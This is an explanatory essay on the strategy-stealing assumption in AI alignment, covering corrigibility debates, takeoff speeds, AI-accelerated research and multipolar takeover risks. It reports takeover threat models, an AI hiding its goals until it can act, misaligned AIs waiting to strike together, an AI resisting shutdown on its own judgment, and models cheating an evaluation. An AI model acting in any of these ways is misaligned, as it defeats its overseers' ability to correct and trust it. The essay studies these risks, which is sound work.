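This is right if people set aside a fund for the future and leave it to grow. If they keep spending some of the returns, they fall further behind each year. For example, if the AIs' resources grow by 10 percent a year and the humans' by 9 percent, the AIs' share of the total rises from 1 percent to half in about 500 years. Dai separately objected that people might decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, and by then even a one-time loss could have put much of what the universe had to offer out of their reach.

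### Close enough to true?

Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as researchers think about the possible failures separately. Alignment research can then aim for an AI that lets its users gain influence as effectively as anyone else, which is a more modest target than an AI that knows what a good future looks like.

Many readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. Twenty-three of them estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to true to act on. Eighteen put it below 50 percent, and the median was 28 percent. Steven Byrnes, the sceptic of amplification, said 20 percent, and Kokotajlo said 21. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll doesn't show what researchers in general think, but the list of failures is more persuasive than Christiano meant it to be.

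He was also optimistic because a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad without having to copy the minority. Taylor's paper gives an extreme example, a game in which the players who choose the most popular action share everything. If there are 1,000 possible actions and a majority secretly agrees on one at random, an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the majority can expect at least 99.9 percent of the total.

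This is probably the best answer to threats and recklessness, but it makes the success story depend more on coordination. Part of the contender's appeal in Dai's comparison was that it didn't assume strong global coordination. Stopping a dangerous minority requires people to notice it and agree on what to do while they are still the majority.

### Following a user who can't follow the plan

Dai thought that many of these failures came from a basic tension in the kind of agent Christiano wanted to build. A corrigible AI respects its user's short-term preferences, and users make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy that an unaligned AI could simply carry out.

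Christiano answered that he had meant broader preferences than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." He had in mind something more like asking the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it, or even to acquire flexible influence that the user can use later.

But his earlier writing had described much narrower preferences. In one example, the AI learns that its user wants to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and it doesn't pursue very different goals in order to better serve the user's long-term values. Dai suspected that the vague term let Christiano argue for safety with one meaning and for competitiveness with another.

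Christiano replied that those narrow agents were only candidates for the distillation step and couldn't be expected to exceed their overseer. The AI people finally use would learn from a much smarter overseer, whose judgments about resources would take into account everything unaligned AIs know. By preferences he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what the user would want after thinking it through properly. He argued that corrigibility makes no sense otherwise. A user may be unable to tell whether they are still in control, so an AI that keeps them in control can't rely only on their current impression.

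Readers still found this hard to pin down. A reader called riceissa listed six things that "short-term" could mean, including how far ahead the preference looks, how much the user has reflected, and whether the user can understand the plan or only evaluate it with help. Alignment researcher Abram Demski asked whether an AI that served short-term preferences on reflection would feed people junk food, since on reflection they do like the taste. Christiano replied that the preferences are about the near future, but that the user ranks near futures partly by where they lead, which would rule out the junk food. He also first denied using "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably, then admitted that he had done so in one earlier post.

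Dai then compared the situation to a chess game against a superhuman AI. He might know his opponent was gaining better positions, but he could only respond by handing every move to his own AI that played to win. Christiano thought that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as it would by looking for a strategy that helps with a wide range of long-term goals. If the user believes other agents are collecting more useful resources, the AI serves the user better by collecting those too.

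So Christiano does want the AI to choose the moves, which answers the charge of equivocation fairly well. But safety then depends heavily on whether the AI correctly predicts what its user would want on reflection. Dai's example was an AI that might resist being turned off because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano replied that designers might want to enforce corrigibility even where the user wouldn't prefer it on reflection. He also expected that if an AI understood people well enough to follow this discussion and still decided not to be corrigible, it would be right on average.

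Dai pointed out that the AI would also have to learn the right way to extrapolate a person's reflection, and start from the right person in the right state of mind. He didn't think anyone had shown that these things were easy to learn. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way to fail was to end up with one that wasn't. He had already said that he mostly intended to give up on explaining himself for now, because it seemed too hard.

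Dai asked what exactly a person and an AI do when they "steal" a strategy, and how this keeps the AI both correctable and competitive. Christiano described what the AI should achieve, but not the procedure. The disagreement matters most when the user wants something different from what the AI predicts the user would want on reflection. If the AI defers to the user, it may lose to its rivals, but if it acts on its prediction, its safety depends on how accurate that prediction is.

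### Equally good at every goal

An AI can also cause trouble if it is much better at advancing some of its user's goals than others. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020), Hubinger gives the example of an AI that does whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is far better at making money, he may give it a lot of power to do so without noticing that his other values are losing out. Even if he notices, competition from companies with similar AIs might force him to do it anyway.

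Hubinger proposed a way to measure this imbalance. It compares a model with a procedure that ranks all possible actions by how well they serve some goal, then picks one at random from the best fraction q, with simpler actions more likely to be picked. A model that does as well as this procedure has −log₂ q bits of optimization power for that goal. For instance, picking from the best 1/1,024 of actions corresponds to 10 bits. A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the models it produces have about the same number of bits for every goal that people might want to give them. Formally, the standard deviation across those goals should be small.

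Suppose a method yields 20 bits for profit but only 10 for the state of the world. Its models find roughly one-in-a-million actions for profit and one-in-a-thousand actions for the world. The standard deviation of the two bit values is 5. For a method that yields 12 bits for both, it is zero.

One commenter noticed that the score can vary for uninteresting reasons, because a goal that takes longer to describe also needs a more complicated model. A suggested fix was to correct for the length of the description. The measure also rewards evenness regardless of strength, so a method that was equally weak at everything would pass easily. The measure can therefore supplement a comparison with the unaligned benchmark but can't replace it.

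Christiano's assumption is about a world with many competing agents. Hubinger's definition applies to a single AI or training method, so it would still be useful if one AI dominated or if the leading AIs were all much alike. Hubinger thought that training methods in 2020 already favoured goals that are easy to measure. The later shift to training on tasks that a computer can check gives more reason for concern, because no computer can check whether the world is in good shape.

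### Values that are bad at competing

Suppose researchers removed that imbalance too, so that anyone could direct a superhuman AI at any goal with no loss of capability. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values might still lose because of their content.

He separated this from whether humans can compete as workers, and he thought they clearly couldn't in the long run. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't do the guarding, but the parent's values still guide the work. Similarly, AIs could do all the work in the future while human values determined its purpose.

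Carlsmith also set aside conflicts that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races. All the parties to these conflicts would prefer to stop, so they have a reason to make an agreement. His main worry was a competitor with no such reason, one that values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. He called such agents "locusts", though he came to regret the word.

In a race to settle the universe, burning up a whole galaxy might get a civilization to the next one 1 percent faster. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people wouldn't burn it, and neither would an AI that wanted to fill it with paperclips. The two could agree to slow down. A "locust", which only wants to spread as fast as possible, would burn the galaxy and have no interest in an agreement. Nobody else could copy its strategy without giving up what they wanted the galaxy for.

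Less exotic competitors could have similar advantages. They might ignore some ethical limits, as Kokotajlo had also pointed out, or use methods that involve a great deal of suffering. Some might win just because they don't consider whether what they're doing is wrong. Dai had suggested in reply to Christiano that an unaligned AI might even build suffering into its strategy deliberately, so that decent agents couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

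Carlsmith concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures probably require people to prevent or restrain some kinds of competition. This frightened him because it could mean banning certain kinds of mind or limiting growth and settlement in space. A power strong enough to enforce such rules might become a tyranny, or keep the world from ever learning anything new. He also thought a world of locusts might have some value, because they would have to be highly intelligent to win, and any sufficiently sophisticated mind may be conscious.

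A member of the audience suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but he wanted people to check for other possible failures before relying on that. He also conceded that his argument was a little unfair, because he could give the competitor any possible values, and it would be astonishing if none had an advantage over ours. Locusts might never arise, so his argument is better evidence that the assumption can fail than that it will.

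One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80 percent. If defence does win, people could keep the galaxies they reached first. The 80 percent estimate implies that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. The same commenter thought two other dangers might be comparably serious. Someone with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached. And if the first probes to arrive get to keep what they find, a civilization that delays expanding while it decides what it wants could lose most of the universe to one that starts sooner.

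## What the story assumes about the speed of AI progress

An aligned AI can match an unaligned rival only if it is ready by the time the rival is in use. If AI improves slowly, an aligned version that arrives a little late will still be nearly as good as the rival. If AI improves very fast, the same delay could leave the aligned version too far behind to compete.

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. But the research group AI Impacts points out that people are usually vague about what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred.

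Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) offers a more exact test, based on world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than ordinary growth. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

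Christiano's main argument for a slow takeoff is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first. A slightly worse version of an AI that could transform the world would still have an enormous effect, and someone would have a good reason to build it. If a company can raise money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth raising half as much to train a less capable one that could transform the economy, and collecting the profits in the meantime.

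He thought this argument had a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent.

### What a three-month delay costs

The success story depends on gradual progress partly because each model has to be aligned before it becomes one of the overseer's helpers in training the next. The helpers have a reasonable chance of understanding what a new model is doing if it is only slightly more capable than they are, but if it is far more capable, they may miss the behaviour they are supposed to catch.

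Gradual progress also gives developers time to fix problems. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Today, developers can fix a jailbreak in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to find every serious one before release, because the model could become too powerful to modify safely.

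The other reason is competition. Suppose the aligned version of each AI arrives three months after the unaligned version. If capability doubles every year, the aligned AI is behind by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. If capability doubles every month, it is behind by a factor of 2³, or eight.

| Time for capability to double | Gap after a three-month delay | Longest delay that keeps the gap within 10 percent |
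|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.19 times | 50 days |
| 6 months | 1.41 times | 25 days |
| 3 months | 2 times | 13 days |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4 days |

There is no agreed unit of capability, so these numbers only illustrate Kokotajlo's point that date competitiveness matters most when progress is fast. An alignment method that needs three extra months of work could be acceptable in the first row and useless in the last.

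The danger is that somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world, before the aligned versions catch up. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers whether this could happen even if AI resembled the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At 100 times the speed, a lead of about five weeks would equal a ten-year lead then. It is much less clear whether such a lead would be enough to take over the world, and the review admits that one of the main arguments in the original post was seriously flawed.

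People who expect a fast takeoff therefore tend to want a different plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a fast takeoff, a single team with the first transformative AI would have complete control over what happened next. It could do everything right without lobbying any government, but it would have to get the technical details right in advance. In a slow takeoff, it makes more sense to prepare governments and companies to guide a long series of new technologies. Dai's pivotal tool fits a fast takeoff, and the contender fits a slow one.

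### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021, then argued about it with him. In the published transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) agree that a slightly worse AI will probably come first but disagree about how much it will be able to do.

Yudkowsky thought that a technology could have nearly all the right parts and still have almost no effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. He also couldn't think of a cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

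His most important example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are very similar, but humans can travel to the Moon and chimpanzees can't get even a tenth of the way. Christiano had already argued that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so a sudden improvement in that ability needn't surprise us. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful from the beginning, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly.

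Yudkowsky didn't think the matter was settled by what evolution selected for. A fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain gave humans a huge range of new abilities, so at least one design must allow such a jump, and AI developers might come across another. This shows that a jump is possible, but not how likely one is with today's methods, which start from a different point and improve in a different way.

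He also rejected the idea that mediocre self-improvement must come long before excellent self-improvement. In a nuclear chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 more, the reaction dies out, but if they lead to 1,001, it grows. These rates differ by only 0.2 percent, but after 10,000 generations the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about as much.

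Another of his arguments is more worrying for amplification, because it doesn't require a jump in ability. Suppose an AI wants something its developers don't. If it can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing, it has a reason to behave well until it is confident of hiding everything, and then to act. Its behaviour changes all at once, even if its ability to hide improved smoothly. A team that checked each generation and found nothing wrong would have learned little about the next one.

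In his reply, Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling took a year. He expected AI to overtake them when it was about as fast as they were, just as cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when it reached a similar speed. He estimated that AI would then take about a year, not a few weeks, to double its impact.

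Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. Yudkowsky asked whether slow journal editors would be enough to make this prediction fail. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, with all the real bottlenecks included.

That sequence is less reassuring than "slow" suggests. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into a year. A developer who stays three months behind is one completed doubling behind after nine months, two after ten and a half, and three after eleven and a quarter. In practice, bottlenecks would stop the sequence at some point, but even on Christiano's view, gradual progress protects latecomers mainly at the start.

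Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky's confident predictions were mostly about what happens after AI becomes extremely powerful. In a later conversation (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), they discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view. A few weeks earlier, he had noted a small piece of evidence in Christiano's favour.

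Coding assistants have since developed much as Christiano expected, with no single release taking them from useless to able to do everything. In 2021 he thought OpenAI's Codex was not yet useful, and he predicted a series of gradually better assistants that would greatly speed up programming. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code going into the company's products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* (2026).

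Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AI safety assumes "approximate continuity," meaning that AI's general ability won't make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. If that holds, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of AI and correct them before the next. The assumption is weaker than assuming a slow takeoff, because the inputs could grow very quickly, especially if AI does the research.

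### AI research speeds up

That now seems to be happening. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It may also exaggerate how sudden the change was, since a model could start to count as leading a task when its share of the work rises from slightly below half to slightly above.

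Leading 26 percent of the work doesn't by itself make research much faster. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger.

METR investigated the overall effect for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that figure too.

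In the main measurement, an index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other kinds of work. Progress before October 2025 might also have been unusually slow.

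Human researchers still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast, which suggests something else was limiting its progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review had become the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

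This supports Christiano's picture, in which people and AI speed up research together but bottlenecks keep the overall speedup well below what individual researchers experience. But the faster pace makes the two parts of the plan that need time harder to carry out. If capability doubled every year at the old pace, it now doubles every six months, and an aligned version that is three months late trails by a factor of 1.41, up from 1.19.

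There is also less time to check each model. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. So in roughly the time METR needed for one investigation, the company trained about two new models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each faster generation leaves less time to make sure a model is safe before it helps to build its successor. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

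Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August it said it hadn't reached the threshold. By November, Ajeya Cotra, who described amplification in 2018 and now works at METR, thought it probably had. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

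METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident. Outsiders can't easily check its reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining exactly what caused the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster.

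### Forecasts for 2027

The report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. That December it made its forecasts about three years later, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he then made his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers earlier, moving it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

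In the group's latest update, from November 2026, all the forecasters predicted that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, had previously expected AI to be able to take over AI research around 2030. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change. Mowshowitz covers the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

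It is hard to put much weight on exact dates that moved three years later and then three years earlier within twelve months, especially when the latest move depends heavily on a single company. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent and thought some people were overreacting. But even a one-in-four chance of such rapid progress would be a serious problem for a plan that can't cope with it.

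Christiano has also changed his mind about the speed of AI progress. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Mowshowitz's notes, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also record him saying that his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress.

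He now thinks AI could make ten years of progress in one. An aligned version that arrived three months late would then be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. He therefore wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready, although aligned AI that could compete was attractive partly because it didn't seem to need an agreement to pause.

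A pause could also create the sudden jump it was meant to prevent. Christiano said in 2021 that a fast takeoff was very likely if people held back from using AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. By then they would have a much more capable AI to use. A pause is safer if developers improve their oversight during it and lift the restrictions gradually.

If the most aggressive forecasts come true, takeoff will probably be fast by Christiano's test. World output is far from doubling in four years, so a superintelligent AI built in 2027 could produce the first one-year doubling without a four-year doubling before it. This could happen even if each model were only moderately better than the last. The test was meant to show whether people would have time to adapt, but AI can improve quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy barely changes.

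Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect that gap to last. In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organizations will determine how fast it affects the world. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended tasks, which is a good reason to interpret METR's index cautiously.

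If they are right, the part of the assumption about competition is more likely to hold than the forecasts suggest. A company whose AI is three months ahead still has to persuade customers to use it, satisfy regulators and get factories built, and aligned versions can catch up in the meantime.

Yudkowsky also expected institutions to slow AI's effects on the economy, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought growth would stay close to its usual rate until an AI became capable enough to get around the institutions, so people would have little warning. Slow adoption gives even less support to the other part of the assumption, about aligning each model before it helps with the next, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators.

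## What the story assumes about a world of many competing AIs

Even if AI progress is slow enough for aligned AIs to keep up, they will share the world with AIs that other people have built for their own purposes. The success story assumes a multipolar world, with several comparably powerful AI developers or systems and no dominant one. It also assumes that many people have aligned agents of similar ability, and that although some agents are unaligned, the aligned ones are strong enough to stop them from taking over.

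That balance could fail in several ways. The AIs might all turn out to be unaligned. A single hostile agent might do damage that many friendly ones can't prevent. Owners of aligned agents might compete so fiercely that they lose control of their own organizations, or a few of them might use their agents to seize power.

### Aligned together or misaligned together

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, who also proposed the measure of compatibility with strategy-stealing, argued that aligned and unaligned AIs would probably never exist at the same time. He expected the first highly advanced AI to be extremely expensive to train but cheap to run, so its developer could run many copies and most other organizations would rather license it than train their own. A government that didn't trust a foreign AI might still build its own, but it would copy the method that had already worked because a failed training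 run would cost so much. Reckless groups would be able to afford such a system only later, when the leading AIs were far ahead of theirs.

Hubinger also expected this similarity to last. If the first AI is good at alignment research and helps to build the next one, the next should be about as well aligned.

Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 20 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI. If their results are independent, there is a 67 percent chance of a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs, and only a 0.03 percent chance that all five are misaligned. If they all use the same method and succeed or fail together, the chance that all five are misaligned rises to 20 percent, and an aligned AI would never have misaligned rivals.

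This would make the first system's alignment critical even if progress were slow. Hubinger also thought that people might get no warning. A lone misaligned AI might act too early and get caught, because its developers could otherwise replace it. Misaligned AIs that share goals lose less if one replaces another, so they could wait and all act at once.

Commenters doubted that imitators would copy everything, since a competitor might leave out the first developer's alignment work if it doesn't make the AI better at everyday tasks. Hubinger answered that anyone building an AI will want it aligned, and that copying the first developer is the easiest and least risky way to align it. This is plausible for alignment that customers notice, such as whether an assistant does what they ask, but less so for precautions against rare disasters, which a competitor could drop for years without visible harm.

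Another commenter expected developers to share algorithms but fine-tune their models or train them further on different data, which could leave some models aligned and others not. Hubinger thought that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mostly specifies which task it should do, without changing what it is trying to achieve.

The same commenter disagreed that there would be no warning. An incompetent AI might try to deceive people and fail, or a researcher might demonstrate the deception before it did any harm. Neither becomes less likely just because AIs resemble one another. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 partly supports this view, because OpenAI's models misbehaved seriously and people found out. But those models were trying to cheat on an evaluation, whereas Hubinger was worried about AIs that hide long-term goals.

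Similar AIs may also be bad at watching one another, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that a shared failure looks like success to a person monitoring them, because several agents have checked the work and agree. A plan that relies on aligned AIs to keep unaligned ones in check therefore needs some variety among the aligned ones.

Christiano told Hubinger that he also expected AIs to be fairly similar in how well aligned they were, and that he still considered strategy-stealing important. That makes sense if he also had in mind Hubinger's version, which applies to each AI separately. But similarity makes Christiano's picture of a 99 percent majority much less reassuring, because the whole majority could fail at once.

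### When attacking is easier than defending

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd considered what would happen if every AI did try to do what its owner wanted. He doubted that anyone would use the first such AI to stop others from being built, because in a fairly slow takeoff it would have to rely on ordinary methods such as hacking rival projects, which might fail or even start a nuclear war. So more and more people would acquire AIs that can improve themselves.

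Herd feared that sooner or later someone would tell their AI to hide, build automated factories, make itself smarter and take over. If the factories weren't safe on the surface, the AI could put them underground or far from Earth. He compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, but they all do worse if everyone betrays than if no one does.

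The risk depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 0.1 percent chance of giving that order in any year. With nine owners, the number of nuclear powers, there is about a 0.9 percent chance that at least one gives it in a given year. With 1,000 owners, the chance is 63 percent.

Whether a takeover attempt succeeds depends on the balance between attack and defence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes what security researchers call the "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders have to protect every weak point but an attacker needs only one. If defenders stop 99 percent of attacks, they have only a 37 percent chance of stopping 100 in a row. It also suggests that an AI needn't be especially powerful to attack, because if it expects its developers to shut it down, it might prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat.

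According to Herd, Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in 2022 but was more worried about misaligned AIs attacking before society had strengthened its defences, above all by starting a nuclear war. Herd thought this less likely because he expected the first AIs to follow instructions and their owners not to order anything apocalyptic.

One reader objected that if whoever attacks first wins, a responsible group could also act first and stop everyone else from building AI, so preventing the spread can't be as hard as Herd claims. The reply was that such an act could succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that the worst person might carry it out.

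Others doubted that attack has such a large advantage. One thought it came close to that only in biotechnology. Another expected that AIs able to multiply factories and machines very quickly would help defenders about as much as attackers. Herd answered that the worst people would start first, because decent ones would hesitate to turn the Moon into weapons factories. Neither side had much evidence, and the attacker's advantage probably varies by type of weapon.

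Readers also suggested that superhuman advisers would warn their owners against a ruinous fight and propose a way to cooperate. And more armed powers might improve deterrence, since an aggressor would face more enemies. But deterrence works only on attackers who can be identified and who have something to lose. An AI that builds up its strength in secret can't be identified, and the people who want everyone to die, whom Dai had mentioned to Christiano, have nothing to lose.

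Herd concluded that the world could probably survive a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hoped that the first people to speak with a superhuman AI would be alarmed enough to declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their AI, and share the benefits to win over other governments. An AI used this way is closer to Dai's pivotal tool than to the contender, which was supposed to work without a global agreement or limits on who has access.

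### Losing control without an attacker

Andrew Critch, who works on risks from interactions among many AIs and institutions, doesn't think disaster requires an attack. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that can run a company better than its managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. Soon, mostly automated companies supply one another with materials, buildings and electricity, and need nothing from anyone else.

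These companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it very hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time people are sure that the companies aren't working for human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of the story. Engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. The ending is the same in every version. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. It may be easier to persuade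 the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away. Similarly, aligning one company's AI might achieve little if the competitive pressure stays the same.

Christiano replied that these companies seemed misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned company would also automate, trade and invest as efficiently as possible, but its profits would still go to its shareholders. He asked why an AI in charge of such a company wouldn't tell the board what was happening, and why, if oxygen ran short, it wouldn't work as hard to secure oxygen for people as electricity for factories.

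Critch answered that by then the board would have told the AI to stop checking in, because the meetings made the company too slow. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because small shortfalls can compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

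That calculation applies only if errors build up uncorrected, and Christiano's corrigible AI is meant to help people correct them. But correction takes some of the owners' time, and the boards in Critch's story have stopped spending that time so they can stay competitive. Critch and Christiano agreed that preserving human values would take only a tiny share of resources in the long run. Critch was more worried about the beginning, when companies that ignored human values might quickly pull ahead.

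In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of argument from companies to culture and government, calling the process "gradual disempowerment". Societies have always needed people's work, which has kept institutions at least partly aligned with people's interests. If AI replaces that work, a state has less reason to represent its citizens, and a society can adopt ideas that make people unproductive without weakening its economy. They concluded that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions isn't enough to stop this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

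*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this conclusion. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned. As long as people had most of the money, they could decide which culture to pay for. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to avoid losing control. The post estimates that if alignment is solved, a future in which everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment.

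According to the same post, the danger is more convincing if AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Companies could then compete to sell assistants that flatter their users and play down distant risks. People might even come to think it was fine for AIs to spend a growing share of the world's income on their own projects. But this partial misalignment may not last, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be seriously misaligned.

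A participant in another discussion of the paper reduced the disagreement to a simple model. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, but only if its human members are sure to stay in charge. The more powerful team survives, and the participant expected that to be team A, with its humans no longer in control.

The model shows where the disagreement lies. Christiano wants team B's condition to put it at almost no disadvantage, which would make the two teams about equal. In the model, even a small disadvantage is fatal, but only because the weaker team dies at the end of the week. A real company that is 1 percent less efficient usually just earns a little less. A critic of the paper made the related point that people can let AIs make all the decisions and still control who gets to spend the profits.

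Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticizes the gradual scenarios, but for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without real opposition, since every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. He expects people to notice, organize and resist. The mere expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank by making its customers withdraw their money. Resistance might prevent a gradual loss of human control, but it could also produce the kind of conflict that favours attackers.

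### A few people with the best agents

Unless its designers add other limits, an AI that does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. If senior officials in a government or an AI company had exclusive access to such AI, they could use it to build up enough power to stage a coup.

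Today even dictators need people to fight for them and run the government, and soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse to take part in a coup. Perfectly obedient AIs wouldn't refuse, so solving alignment in Christiano's narrow sense could remove an important safeguard. According to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

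Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse and audit their models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person. They also want companies to share their best systems with several groups, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier.

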